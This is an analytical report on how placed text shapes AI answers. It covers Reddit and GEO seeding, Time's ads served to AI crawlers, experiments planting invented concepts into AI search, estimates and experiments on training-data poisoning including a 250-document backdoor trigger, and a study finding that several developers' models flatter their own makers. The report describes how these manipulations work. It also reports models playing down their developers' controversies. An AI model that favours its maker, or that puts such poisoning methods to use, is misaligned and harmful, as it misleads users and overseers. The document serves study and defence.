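In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said that sellers of these products were covertly posting in the forum so that chatbots would pick up the posts, according to *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026). Moderators read many posts and so are well placed to notice a campaign, but they also described an explosion of interest in peptides, and some of the posts they disliked may have come from enthusiasts. Finding out whether the sellers succeeded would require comparing chatbots' answers from before and after the posts.

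*Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) reports that Otterly, one of the 13 GEO providers, built four Reddit communities for a 60-day experiment and added artificial engagement to them. AI systems cited the communities 474 times before Reddit removed all four, with their 240 posts, for content manipulation. Otterly sells software for tracking AI citations, so it has an interest in making such citations look obtainable.

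These citations came through retrieval. Reddit licenses its posts to Google, so placed posts might also reach training data, but neither case shows that they did.

On 15 March 2026, China's consumer rights day, an exposé described providers that mass-produced promotional articles, invented product reviews and passed off nonexistent experts as hospital doctors. In one case, someone entered a made-up smart wristband into a GEO system, which automatically wrote and published several articles about it. Some AI platforms then recommended the wristband to people who asked about health trackers. Several platforms also included an obscure liquor brand in their top tens after small websites ranked it, without evidence, above the famous brands Moutai and Wuliangye. In both cases, the platforms probably retrieved the articles when answering, since a model can't learn about a new product until a developer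 trains it on the articles.

The trade continued after the exposé, and 北京青年报 found that providers had mostly changed their sales language, from influencing AI answers to "source management" and improving how accurately models understand a brand.

### Time's ads for AI agents

Time magazine openly sells ads in plain-text copies of its web pages, which it began making for AI systems in June 2026. The ads started on 28 July, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). The first buyers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute, a professional body. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* explains that the advertising company Mobian writes each ad as a list of questions and answers, which the client approves. Human visitors to the site don't see these ads. The company Oasy also promotes "generative engine advertising",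 according to The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026).

Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, explained the purpose in Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents*: "It's about getting those brand facts into that knowledge layer of the AI." "Knowledge layer" could refer to retrieval or training. Howard added that agents often store what they collect so they don't have to return to the page, which sounds more like a search index than a model's weights.

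Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, requested the same Time pages under the names of different crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Requests under the name of Google's search crawler returned the normal page. Requests under the names of crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity returned a plain-text copy, and about a quarter of these copies contained an ad. The ad came before the article and took up 41% to 70% of the page. It contained questions, such as which banks offer early direct deposit, and answers that named the advertiser first.

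Whether training crawlers receive the ads is less certain. *Бренды платят за влияние на ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the site refused a test request from the developer Schmalbach (*TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, 2026), who was imitating GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Lane got the same result at first. When he sent the request with different software, the site served him the ads, and he now thinks it had rejected his first attempt for looking like a script. But Lane was also imitating GPTBot, and the real crawler might get a different response. Time's server logs would settle what GPTBot receives, but not whether OpenAI keeps the ads in its training data.

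Mobian measures the ads' success by putting the same questions to AI search engines and tracking how often, how favourably and how accurately they describe the brand. It is therefore evaluating its own product, and any improvement might come from the bank's other marketing. Mobian could test the ads better by randomly choosing which facts about the bank to include, then checking whether AI answers repeat those facts more often than the ones it left out.

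### Where marketing becomes deception

Much GEO is ordinary marketing. A company can correct errors on its own website, publish test reports and make its pages easy for software to process, and customers may get better answers. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told 北京青年报 that the test for illegal "poisoning" is whether the information is false. This covers false praise as well as false attacks on a rival, so invented rankings and reviews would fail that test.

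However, text can mislead without containing a false statement, as when a peptide seller poses as a customer in an otherwise accurate post. Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association says that China's Advertising Law also covers advertisements that people can't recognise as advertisements.

Time's case is harder to judge. Each ad begins with a "sponsored content" label and names the client. Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, argues that the ads give models current, accurate facts that they can use or ignore. But retrieval systems often split long pages into pieces, and Lane points out that a piece from the middle of an ad carries no label. A customer might then see the bank's claim with Time named as the source. Time could make this less likely by repeating the label beside every answer in the ad.

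### The invented-concept experiment

Liu and colleagues measured what placed text can do by posting about things that didn't exist. They first put 120 questions to ten AI search tools and recorded which sites the tools cited. Then they published articles on nine of the most-cited sites that accepted their posts. The articles covered three topics:

- an invented concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", supposedly a technique for spacecraft fuel tanks
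- an opinion, on whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years
- an invented product, a split keyboard

Each article contained made-up names and figures, such as a 94.7% improvement, which the researchers could recognise in an AI answer. They then questioned all ten tools every day for a week.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing one, after a tool's first citation | Answers repeating an invented detail, after first citation | Share of all answers citing one (approximate) |
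|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% | 39% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% | 5% |
| Keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% | 9% |

The middle columns leave out tools that never cited an article, which makes placement look more effective than it was. The last column includes every tool, assuming the week's 1,004 answers were spread evenly over the three topics.

The concept did well partly because the web contained nothing else about it. When someone asked about programmers' jobs, the planted articles had to compete with years of genuine discussion. The keyboard was also invented, but people asking which keyboard to buy can get answers about real ones. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, because the topics differed in several ways. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, notes that four English-web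 tools cited the concept. Of these, only Perplexity cited the opinion articles, and none cited the keyboard during the week.

A follow-up with ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop and a theme park, succeeded for nine. This confirms that a few posts can supply the answer when nobody else has written about a subject. It is much weaker evidence that a company could displace well-known rivals in a crowded market, although the Chinese liquor brand apparently did.

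The choice of site mattered a great deal. In a separate comparison, single articles on often-cited sites were visible in the first round of testing, while 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site got no citations within a week. Some tools also cite their owners' sites far more often than other tools do. ByteDance sites received 25.9% of the citations from Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, which was 13.5 times their share from other tools.

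The researchers deleted the main articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept when the experiment ended on day 15. Search systems can keep copies of pages, so a deleted page may still affect answers for a short time. The study didn't test whether any model learned the material in training.

Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO provider $14 to promote a fictitious imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the provider had published 13 posts on five sites. An hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated details that the researchers had invented. This was one purchase tested on one tool, but it shows each step from payment to answer.

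### What a checker can look for

The signs below are reasons to investigate, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical pages on several sites | Promotional articles from one GEO system | News sites reprinting a press release |
| Sources that cite each other, with no original report or test | Reviews that all lead back to one marketing article | A genuine original that has gone offline |
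| New accounts, or old ones that abruptly change subject | The $14 posts came from accounts that had promoted unrelated products | A new customer, or a blogger with wide interests |
| Many pages appearing at once | 13 posts in 28 minutes | A product launch |
| Several AI systems confidently praising an unknown product in similar words | A new brand that they all treat as an established favourite | The maker's official description |

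A checker can look for these signs by working backwards from an AI answer.

1. Ask the question several times in new conversations, with different wording, and save the answers and cited pages. Both may have changed by the next day.
2. Search for distinctive phrases and figures from the answer, and find the earliest page that contains them.
3. Group pages that copy one another and count each group as a single source. The 13 posts for $14 count as one, even though they appeared on five sites.
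4. Check when each account opened and what it used to post about.
5. Ask again with web search turned off. If the claim disappears, the system was probably retrieving it. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, especially if the text was online before the developer collected its training data.

A careful provider can avoid many of these signs by varying the wording and spreading out the posts. Nobody knows how many campaigns such checks would catch or how many honest companies they would flag. Liu and colleagues warn against calling a single page paid GEO without outside evidence. Even proof of a campaign doesn't show who ordered it, since an agency may have used methods its client didn't know about. Contracts, invoices and account records are much better evidence, but usually only the companies, the platforms or a court can obtain them.

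### What platforms and regulators have done

Reddit said in July 2026 that AI tools had cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and were removing nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). These figures don't measure how much covert marketing remains. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that Reddit requires proof of a human operator only from accounts it already suspects are bots. A marketer who types posts by hand would pass that check.

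Less than two weeks after Time's ads for AI agents became public, Perplexity blocked them from influencing its search index. Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’* reports that the company warned publishers who use such ads that they risk a lower trust score, but didn't explain how it blocks the ads. Protecting users is a good reason to block them, but Perplexity also has a commercial interest in controlling who makes money from its answers. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of all ten AI search tools, and the makers of six, including ChatGPT and Google AI, acknowledged them.

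China's internet regulator has made "AI data poisoning" a priority of an enforcement campaign against AI misuse. 北京青年报 also reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, now ranks its sources. Government sites, registered company sites and central state media are in the top tier, licensed local and trade media can provide supporting evidence, and unlicensed blog accounts count as high-risk. This should make mass posting from blog accounts less effective, but it should have less effect on paid articles on news sites, which GEO providers already buy because AI systems give those sites more weight.

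Some Chinese journalists and academics want the regulator to go further and issue an official list of sources that models should prioritise, with mainstream media at the top. Those outlets would be interested parties too. Wang Sheng of People's Daily Online, a state news site, told the newspaper that the March exposé was good news for the media because models will favour reliable sources. An official list could keep out fake reviews, but it could also give state media more influence over AI answers.

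## Estimating how much placed text reaches training and what it changes

Placed text can also reach training data. Since late 2025, researchers have estimated how often this happens and how it changes models, mostly using simulations and small models.

### From web page to corpus

Many builders of open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its contents depend partly on which site owners ask crawlers to stay away. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied state-run and public news outlets in FineWeb, a large corpus made from Common Crawl. Among these outlets' English pages, the share from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It rose most steeply after mid-2024, when independent outlets opted out of crawling. (These figures apply 2025 ratings of state control to every year. With 2022 ratings, the share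 rises from 33% to 82%.) The balance of sources can therefore change a lot without anyone placing new text.

After the crawl, a program called an extractor strips out menus, code and layout and keeps what looks like the main text. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Extractor* that the choice of extractor can substantially change which pages pass the same set of filters.

Next, simple filtering rules discard pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. A language classifier keeps pages in the languages the developer wants, and a quality classifier scores each page and drops those with low scores. Deduplication then removes repeated pages or paragraphs. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of that name, reports that paragraph deduplication marked 19.1% of the characters in its web text for removal.

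None of these steps checks whether a page is true. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested code from a service that deliberately feeds AI crawlers faulty material. About two-thirds of the samples contained made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic, but 93.6% of the samples passed a public set of code filters, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. The study also found 564 documents from such anti-AI tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb. These counts are tiny, and the people behind the tools want to disrupt AI training, not sell anything, but the findings show that text written for AI crawlers does reach real training data.

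### The HALFLIFE estimate for public comments

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under a web page would end up in a corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

Each probability after the first covers only the pages that passed the previous stage. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl for comments. In archived copies of the pages that had comments, they replaced real comments with test texts averaging 37.5 words, so they posted nothing on live sites. They then ran the pages through the extractor and filters used to build Dolma 3, the training data for the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025).

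| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Test text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5%, and 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 is about 0.0013, or 0.13% of crawled pages. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which doesn't match its published stage figures.) If a page is known to have comments, a given comment has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus. Having a language model repeatedly revise the test comments did not significantly improve their survival.

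Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because Wikipedia's share is of the finished corpus, while 0.13% is of crawled pages, most of which never enter the corpus. If, say, 10% of all crawled pages did, the 134 pages in the table would be 134 of 10,000, or 1.3% of the corpus.

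Other corrections point to a smaller effect. The estimate assumes that someone manages to comment on every page that has comments. In a separate count of about 373,000 such pages, only 23% accepted comments without an account. If only those pages counted, the estimate would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. The simulation also leaves out moderators and spam filters, which would remove some of the remaining comments. A Wikipedia article is also a whole document about its subject, whereas a 37.5-word comment is usually a small part of a page about something else.

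The estimate is therefore closer to an upper bound for one pipeline than to a forecast. Commercial developers may crawl, extract and filter text differently, and they rarely publish the details.

The same method gave a very different result for programmatic advertisements, which automated auctions place on pages as they load. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, so the auction never happens. The researchers found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages; 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but about three-quarters of all the advertising units sat in separate frames whose contents don't become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but advertisers had written none of it, as it was all stray code or automatic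 topic suggestions.

Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and advertisements that a publisher puts into its own pages, so this result doesn't cover them. Time's plain-text advertisements for AI agents are of this kind, so a crawler that receives them could easily keep them.

### How far placed text shifts a preference

Placed text matters to a company only if training on it changes the model. To test whether it does, Graf and colleagues chose three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one company. They used 40 for training and held out 20 for testing.

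The researchers trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. The favourable texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to two answers that were identical except for the company's name, and recorded how often the favoured company's version got the higher one. For models trained without the placed text, it did so 52% to 55% of the time. They then fine-tuned every model on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained none of the placed text, and tested it again.

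The table gives the shift in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model size (weights) | 0.001% placed text | 0.01% placed text | 0.1% placed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0, then +1.8 | +9.5, then +5.5 | +18.6, then +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7, then +3.1 | +16.0, then +5.3 | +20.1, then +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5, then +4.2 | +15.1, then +2.9 | +19.6, then +4.9 |
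| 709 million | +11.1, then +1.5 | +17.6, then +2.7 | +20.7, then +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2, then +2.3 | +18.7, then +3.3 | +19.0, then +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the effect was large and consistent. Fine-tuning removed most of it, especially in larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model retained 40% of its shift and the largest retained 14%. The remaining two or three points in the largest model could be noise, since there were only 20 test items per pair of companies and the shift didn't grow with the amount of placed text. In a version without question-and-answer labels, which looks more like ordinary writing, the two largest models ended within 0.3 points of clean models.

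Concluding that commercial models are immune would be risky, because the largest model here is tiny by current standards and nobody has shown that the trend continues in larger models. The test also measures which of two prepared answers a model assigns a higher probability. A customer asking an open question might notice no effect or a larger one.

Dolma 3's final mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, so even the lowest of these rates would mean 59 million tokens about one pair of companies. That is more than a million comments of the length in the HALFLIFE test, far more than in the campaigns that researchers and journalists have documented.

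The table suggests that the amount of placed text may matter more than its percentage of the training data. All the models had about 40 training tokens per weight, so the 65-million-weight model at 0.01% trained on about 260,000 tokens of placed text, and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001% trained on about 284,000. Their shifts before fine-tuning were 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model trained on eleven times as much other text. Shifts in other cells with similar amounts of placed text are also fairly close. If this pattern held for much larger models, a growing corpus would offer less protection than its size suggests.

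### Why 250 documents can plant a trigger but not an opinion

An earlier experiment found the same pattern for a different kind of manipulation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave, in this case by producing gibberish. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and mixed 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents into the training text. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text.

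The "250 documents" experiment doesn't show that a company could make a model favor it with 250 blog posts, though news coverage can easily give that impression. A trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it from the harmful documents. A well-known company already appears in a great many texts, and the model learns from those as well as from the placed ones.

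Placed passages shift the balance of a corpus more when it contains little other text on the subject. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 passages comparing two airlines, half of them favouring each. Adding 250 passages that favour the first raises its share from 50% to 51%. If the corpus has only 20 passages comparing two new brands, again evenly split, the same number of additions raises the first brand's share to 96%. Models don't simply count passages, but the example is consistent with Liu and colleagues' retrieval results, in which their invented fuel-tank technique did much better than their opinion articles on programmers' jobs.

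The two also differ in how they come to light. A model with a trigger behaves normally until someone types the phrase, so ordinary tests miss it. A changed opinion should show up when a tester asks the obvious question. It is also far more useful to a seller, since customers don't type secret phrases. (A brand name could in principle serve as a trigger, in which case the distinction would blur.)

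Gibberish and marketing claims also differ in how often they survive cleaning. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this on pages with test comments, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, but the claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive realistic fine-tuning. In a related test of a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also found that when harmful examples were in the fine-tuning data, their number mattered more than their percentage. This matters to anyone who buys fine-tuning data, because less training would remain to weaken the effect of a seller's mistakes or favours.

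### Evidence from state media

The best evidence that interested parties already influence models through training data concerns governments. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with that news, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24%.

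The researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web text also made answers more favourable, but by less, so only part of the shift comes from the scripting.

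The effect appeared even after standard fine-tuning in English, whereas the small models lost most of their preference for Boeing or Pfizer, but the conditions were very different. Here the scripted news was concentrated in one stretch near the end of training, the fine-tuning was in a different language from the news, and the model had previously seen relatively little Chinese. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely this resembles commercial training. They also found that commercial models gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English, but this kind of test has its own problems.

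A company controls far less text than the Chinese state and can't silence its critics. The nearest commercial parallel would be a brand that dominates what people write about a narrow subject, in a language with few other sources.

### The Wikipedia edits

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a small advocacy group, have claimed a similar influence with far less text. They add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles about restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 of the group's edits on 115 pages and concluded that the edits measurably shape how language models handle animal welfare.

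The study uses data attribution, which means estimating which training documents influenced a model's output. Its first method, TrackStar, works as follows.

1. Take a passage and calculate how each of the model's weights would have to change to predict it slightly better. This list of changes is the passage's gradient.
2. Calculate the gradient for a question in the same way.
3. Measure how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. If they are close, learning from the passage would also help the model with the question.
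4. Repeat this for every passage and rank them.

The researchers ranked 72 Wikipedia sections for Llama 3.1 8B, half of them the group's welfare sections and half other sections from the same articles. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the group's sections made up 68% of the top five places. For 90 general questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, they made up 52%, about what chance would give.

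This shows that the method can distinguish welfare text from other text, but not that the edits influenced Llama, because the ranking includes only 72 sections and none of the model's other training documents. No matter who wrote them, a section on a supermarket's cage-free eggs should match a question about cage-free eggs better than a section on its financial history does.

The second method, MAGIC, comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It records every step of fine-tuning a model on a set of documents, then works backwards through them to estimate how much worse the model would do on a question without a given document. The researchers used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 118 of the group's sections and 118 random chunks of Wikipedia. In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for welfare questions were all the group's, compared with four to six of the top ten for general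 questions. But the comparison text was now about unrelated subjects, so a welfare paragraph by anyone else might have been just as influential.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the group's sections and another on the random chunks, and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens. On the welfare text, the first copy scored 8.4 and the second 12.4, a difference the paper reports as a 32% reduction. The original model scored 11.9.

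The abstract calls this text "held-out", but the methods section describes testing both copies on the two sets of training text. If the methods section is right, much of the improvement may be memorization, because any model gets better at predicting passages it has just been trained on.

The lead author has since published a more basic objection to her own measure. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) explain that perplexity does not separate familiarity with a subject's vocabulary from agreement with a point of view. When they compared texts with nearly the same welfare vocabulary, the differences in perplexity almost vanished. MAGIC also gave unstable results on closely matched texts. Before any fine-tuning, the same small Llama model already preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of 50 test items, so one cannot assume that Wikipedia editors caused a chatbot's sympathy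 for hens.

Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless argue that the edits have already shaped today's leading models, and that the effect on those models is only two to five times weaker than in their experiments. They base this figure on a comparison of pretraining corpus sizes. But the MAGIC and perplexity results come from fine-tuning in which the group's text made up half of all the documents, far more than its share of a pretraining corpus. Even if the amount of text matters more than its percentage, the edits cover about a hundred pages, so few companies or politicians would have more than one or two edited passages.

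One of the three authors belongs to the group under study. The paper discloses the authors' ties to animal welfare organisations and recommends Wikipedia editing to other advocates as a cheap way to influence AI. These interests gave the authors less reason to look for gaps in their evidence, though the gaps would be the same whoever had written the paper.

A more convincing test would train two models on corpora that differ only in whether they contain the articles from before or after the edits. A third model could be trained with the same amount of welfare text written by people outside the group. All three would then answer everyday questions about food and shopping, and people who don't know which model gave which answer would rate the responses. The study measured nothing of this kind and lists the gap between prediction and conversation as future work.

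### What a corpus builder can check

A developer can answer many of these questions better than outsiders because it has the corpus. It can run the HALFLIFE test on its own pipeline by adding harmless, marked passages to a private copy of the crawl and counting how many remain after processing. This would give it a measurement for the model it is building instead of an estimate for Dolma 3.

It can also record where each passage came from. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the page's main text, flagging pages that let anyone post, and comparing snapshots of a page over time to see what visitors have added. A list of suspect websites is much less useful, because only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state media came from known government or news sites. Blocking those sites would have missed most of the copies. Searching for shared wording across all sites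 would find more.

The builder could search the corpus for the same signs of a campaign for a particular brand that an outside checker looks for online. If it finds suspicious pages, it can train one small model with them and one without, then check whether the preference for the brand differs. Data attribution can help choose which pages to leave out, provided the comparison includes other text on the same topic. Both models should also be fine-tuned before the test, since fine-tuning removed most of the effect in Graf and colleagues' experiment.

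Filtering out placed text also removes legitimate pages, and that loss can easily outweigh the benefit when placed text is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million pages contain placed text. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others would remove 900 pages with placed text and about 20,000 legitimate ones, so about 96% of the removed pages would be legitimate. Giving flagged pages less weight in training, or keeping one copy of a repeated claim, would lose less legitimate text than deleting every flagged page.

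The losses from filtering would also be uneven. Removing every comment would protect against covert advertising, but it would also remove customers' complaints while keeping the companies' own pages. According to the study, the Wikipedia edits are accurate, sourced and within the site's rules, so a filter against advocacy would delete true information about how companies treat animals. *Dolma* acknowledges that its filters, like other developers', choose text by "inherently ideological" criteria.

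Small languages have the least training text to spare. Li and colleagues' audit of state media found that these outlets supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages, and that a little over half of those pages came from outlets under state control. Dropping the controlled outlets would remove about a tenth of the Uyghur text available for training, but keeping them would leave the governments that control them with a large influence over what a model learns in that language.

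## Testing a finished model for favour towards a company

Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search it for planted text or use data attribution to trace an answer to its sources. They can still question the finished model and check whether it treats one company better than other developers' models do. Researchers have recently used such tests to study how models discuss their own developers, which brands and news sources they choose, and how readily they recommend a sponsor's product.

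### How to run the test

1. Write questions that differ only in the company named, or collect comparable news stories about several companies.
2. Put every question to models from several developers, each time in a new conversation with the same settings.
3. Repeat each question several times. If the model has to choose between options, swap their order.
4. Have people or other models score the answers by a fixed rule, without knowing which model wrote them.
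5. Compare each model's treatment of the company with other models' treatment of it.

Changing only the company's name in a question keeps everything else equal, but a model may recognise that a story is false when it names the wrong company. Using real stories about each company avoids this problem, but some are much more damaging than others, and the comparison has to allow for that.

Scoring errors can be larger than the favour being measured. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) studied which brands AI systems name. An early version counted a mention of the accounting firm EY wherever those two letters appeared, including in "they" and "key". Correcting the error cut the number of answers naming EY from 2,912 to 437. Automated graders also disagree. In *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), three models graded the same 1,000 replies about sponsored flights.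 The share that recommended the sponsor's flight was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the grader. A tester should therefore read a sample of answers by hand and report the results from more than one grader.

### Why a raw difference proves nothing

Suppose developers A, B and C each have a model, and graders score each model from 1 (harsh) to 5 (kind) on how favourably it discusses bad news about A and B.

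| Model's developer | Stories about A | Stories about B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

A's model scores A 0.8 points more favourably than B. C has no stake in either company, but its model also scores A 0.5 points more favourably than B, probably because the stories about A are less serious. Subtracting C's difference from A's leaves 0.3 points of favour towards A (0.8 − 0.5), a calculation called difference-in-differences. B's model also scores A 0.5 points more favourably than B, the same as C's model, so it shows no favour towards B.

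Comparing the models only on stories about A would also mislead. A's model scores 0.5 points higher than B's on those stories, but it also scores 0.2 points higher on stories about B, so 0.2 of the gap comes from A's model being more favourable in general. Without the third model, the remaining 0.3 could mean that A's model favours A or that B's model favours B.

The same calculation can stop people from reading too much into a published finding. An earlier study found that language models prefer product descriptions written by language models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) points out that all five models in the study chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time, so GPT-4's preference for its own descriptions doesn't by itself show that it favours its own writing. After allowing for this shared taste, the reanalysis found no extra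 preference for a model's own text. Its author runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this interest. *Play Favorites* did find that some models overrate their own answers when grading, so the result may depend on the task.

Difference-in-differences cannot detect favour that all the models share equally. If a brand's placed text had reached every developer's training data, all the models would favour the brand equally and the calculation would give zero. The method works best when a tester expects one developer's models to differ from the rest, for example in how they treat news about that developer.

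### Corporate Loyalty

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down their own developers' controversies. They registered their main hypotheses and methods before questioning the models.

Finke and Casper collected stories from the New York Times and Hacker News, a site where people share technology links, from April 2024 to April 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how damaging and controversial each story was and grouped duplicates. The search found only 12 suitable stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, so they added 15 by hand, along with 17 that outside experts had suggested. They obtained the full text of 206 stories. Using a Google model to help choose the stories should not give Google an advantage, because milder stories about Google would get kinder treatment from every developer's models, and the calculation removes that shared effect.

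Finke and Casper tested three models from each of seven developers. The models included Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They used 25 prompts of the kind a user might type. Some asked for a summary or asked whether the author was fair, while others asked whether to boycott the company or leave a job there. Models from the same seven developers then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on language, content and completeness. The graders were not given the name of the model that wrote each answer.

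The analysis treats each score as a sum:

score = average + model + story + grader + prompt + θ × own + chance,

where "own" is +½ if the story is about the model's developer and −½ if it isn't. The first terms allow for kind models, mild stories, lenient graders and gentle prompts. What remains is θ, the extra kindness a developer's models show to that developer. Finke and Casper scaled it so that 1 would mean full marks for every story about the model's own developer and the lowest marks for all others.

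| Developer | θ | 95% interval | Equivalent on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 | +0.59 points |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 | +0.33 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 | +0.19 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 | +0.14 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 | +0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 | −0.04 |

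The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001 after correcting for seven tests). The intervals for the other three exclude favour as large as OpenAI's estimate.

Grok 4.3 gave one of the most extreme answers when it was shown a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. Asked how the user should change their behaviour towards xAI, it replied, "No changes needed." Most of the favour was far less obvious. If scores for similar answers have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, reliably detecting a difference of 0.14 points would take about 1,000 independent answers in each of the four groups being compared. A single answer, whether flattering or harsh, is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model favours a company.

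Finke and Casper checked two other explanations. The results barely changed when they accounted for which stories broke after a model's training data ended. The graders also showed no detectable favour towards their own developers.

In the study, the newest model from each of the four developers with a significant effect was that developer's least partial. This is weak evidence of improvement, since GPT-5.5 scored 0.031 to GPT-4o's 0.032, and Grok 4.3 was practically tied with another Grok model. The newest models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested and behaving differently.

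Anthropic's models said that a story might be fabricated in 22% of answers about Anthropic, but in only 9% of answers about other companies. This raw difference could arise because the stories about Anthropic sounded less plausible. Checking this would require knowing how often other developers' models questioned the same stories. Two Claude models, but no others, also sometimes disclosed that they were made by Anthropic and told users to weigh their answers accordingly.

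The study also has at most 15 stories about DeepSeek and 12 about Alibaba, so a different set of stories could change the results for those companies by more than the narrow intervals suggest. θ measures how favourably a model treats its maker relative to how competitors' models treat that company. If all the other models were unfairly harsh on xAI, Grok could be accurate and still have a positive θ.

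### Causes other than intent

A model could favour its developer because the company deliberately trained or instructed it to protect the company's reputation. Finke and Casper consider two other explanations. The company might cause the favour by accident, for example by training the model on employees' writing about the company. Or the model might develop a goal of protecting its developer's reputation without anyone having trained it to.

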